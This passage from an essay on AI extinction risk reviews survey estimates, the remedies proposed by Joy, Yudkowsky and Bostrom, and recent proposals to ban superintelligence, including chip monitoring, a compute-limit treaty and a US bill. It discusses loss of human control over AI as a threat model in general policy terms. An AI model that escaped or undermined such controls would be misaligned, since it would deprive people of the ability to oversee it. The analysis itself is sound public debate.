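| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
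| AI specialists in the same tournament | The same | 3% |

In some groups, not everyone answered every question. The two answers from 2023 contradict each other, because a disaster caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI and cannot be more probable than all kinds together. Different people saw the two wordings, and the more detailed one got the higher answer, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Adding a phrase doubled the median, so the median is not a precise measurement. The answers do show that serious concern is common among people who build AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

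The respondents to these surveys underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the experts put it at 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

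Forecasters who considered the danger small because advanced AI seemed far away should now raise their estimates. Those who thought people would keep AI under control have less reason to, since the mistake was about how fast AI would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions in 2025 and found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about the long-term danger, so the tournament results give no clear reason to trust one side over the other.

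The most quoted recent estimates come from individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", but did not define the phrase or set a date. Both know the technology well, but neither published a calculation that others could check.

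### What the early writers recommended

The early writers agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies. An article on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, quotes his proposal "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent and wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

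Joy's precedent also supports his critics, because after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that the new technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The transhumanist Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called worldwide relinquishment obviously unrealistic. Both men looked forward to these technologies, so they had little reason to search hard for a way to stop them.

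In passages that MIRI reprints, Posner wrote that slowing technology down may be "the right response" to the danger of scientific accidents, including accidents with AI. He did not develop the idea for AI. As Parson explains, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific progress, and he compared costs and benefits only for asteroids, accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism.

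Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus. He expected lawmakers to demand unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories because such rules feel safe, but he thought they would not work. He argued that inspectors could check whether a program had certain features but not whether its programmers had understood the problem. Similarly, a law requiring well-organized code would mostly produce code that looks well organized. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was even less competent than the board.

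He feared that an attempted ban would be worse because it would hide AI projects from the public, stop ideas about safety from spreading and leave the lead to groups that cared less about safety. He warned that frightened people might prefer a 5 percent chance of avoiding danger entirely, with a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk, to the certainty of facing a 20 percent risk. The first choice leads to disaster 85.5 percent of the time, but he made up the probabilities used in this calculation. A ban that fails after twenty years might also reduce the risk, if researchers have used the time well.

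Selective support meant choosing which technology should come first and helping to develop it. Yudkowsky liked this approach because every supporter makes some difference, while a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power. His institute therefore set out to build a Friendly AI before anyone built another kind. He predicted that, even in a hurried project, making the AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as much work as the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. His strategy depended heavily on this guess, and twenty-five years later nobody knows how much work a reliably safe superintelligence would take.

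### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence soon

Bostrom also doubted in 2002 that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential. He recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Although he had just listed superintelligence among the likeliest causes of extinction, he put it among the technologies to speed up. He gave his reasons in 2002 and 2003:

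1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risk whatever they do.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from other dangers, especially the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism.
3. Nanotechnology would do little to protect people from superintelligence.
4. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both dangers. If superintelligence comes first, they may have to survive only one.

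Bostrom concluded that the way to minimize the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

If each danger has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If superintelligence comes first and completely removes the other danger, the chance of survival is 80 percent. The reasoning is sound on the question of which technology should come first.

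Waiting may be safer than hurrying, because the danger from superintelligence may shrink if people take longer to prepare. Suppose that ten more years of research would lower that danger from 20 to 10 percent, and that other dangers have a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity in the meantime. Waiting then gives humanity an 85.5 percent chance of survival (0.95 × 0.9), compared with 80 percent if it hurries. Hurrying would be better only if the chance of other dangers destroying humanity in those ten years exceeded about 11 percent.

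Ord's later estimates imply a risk of roughly 7 percent per century from everything except AI, or about 0.7 percent per decade. At that rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI, which he puts at 10 percent, by as little as 0.6 of a percentage point. Bostrom's comparison favored haste mostly because he considered nanotechnology the most likely cause of extinction. Nobody has built the self-copying machines he feared, so a delay would have added much less risk than he expected.

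Bostrom's case for developing superintelligence soon depended on the claim that it would quickly reduce other risks. He did not think that enjoying its benefits sooner was reason enough to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, another paper from 2003, he calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, if future people count as much as present ones.

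### From building it to banning it

In March 2023 Yudkowsky adopted the policy he had once called impossible. He wrote in Time magazine that all large AI training should stop, everywhere and indefinitely, and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He no longer believed that anyone, including his own institute, would learn to make a superintelligence safe in time. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom had likewise accepted a pre-emptive strike, as a last resort, against a country that refused to control dangerous nanotechnology.

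In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that an international authority monitor AI chips. They suggested that nobody be allowed to own unmonitored chips above a limit, which could be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They also proposed a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI methods. Researchers at MIRI later drafted a treaty that would forbid training an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen of the 2024 chips, working at 40 percent of their rated speed, would take about five years to reach that limit, so a group that wanted to break the rule quickly would need hundreds or thousands of chips.

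This answers part of Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against Joy. He had imagined that a lone hacker in a basement would become able to build AI, but the leading models of 2026 required enormous numbers of chips that only a few factories could make. Inspectors can look for factories, data centres and power lines much more easily than they can look for knowledge.

The other part of his old objection, that the skill needed to build AI falls as computers improve, still applies. Better methods have a similar effect. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the treaty's limit in about six years. A long halt would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or also stop research into better methods, and a few people with a good idea are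 much harder to find than a data centre. An authority strong enough to enforce this everywhere would also be dangerously powerful, and a country that suspected others of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

A less detailed proposal came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and public figures from the political left and right. In a poll of 2,000 American adults for the institute, 64 percent thought that superintelligence should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe.

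The statement sets conditions for ending a ban but provides no way to enforce one. Its first condition may be hard to meet, because scientists usually become confident that a machine is safe by testing it, and the ban would forbid building this one. Supporters can reply that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the first superintelligence will differ from those systems in the ways that matter for safety.

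In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine objects that the bill would criminalize existing AI. To stop a superintelligence before it exists, lawmakers have to ban its precursors, and a broad list of precursor traits will cover useful products. In November Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Either law would bind only one country, so the reply to Joy that there is no "we" applies to both.

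Bostrom still objects to a long halt, but for a different reason from the one he gave in 2003. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers mainly the people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century if nothing changes. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. According to his 2009 article, somebody who always kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. If a successful superintelligence could bring that about, a person with 40 years left would increase their life expectancy by taking the gamble as long as the chance of dying in it was below 96 percent.

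That calculation compares taking the gamble now with never taking it, but waiting is also possible. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, so at a risk of 20 percent today, waiting a year saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. For waiting to benefit someone aged 90, who may not live through the year, the reduction would have to be many times larger. Bostrom accepts that some waiting can be worthwhile. He favors moving quickly until such a system is within reach and then pausing briefly before using it fully, when researchers would have the real system to study. Yudkowsky and Soares think that by then it may be too late to pause.
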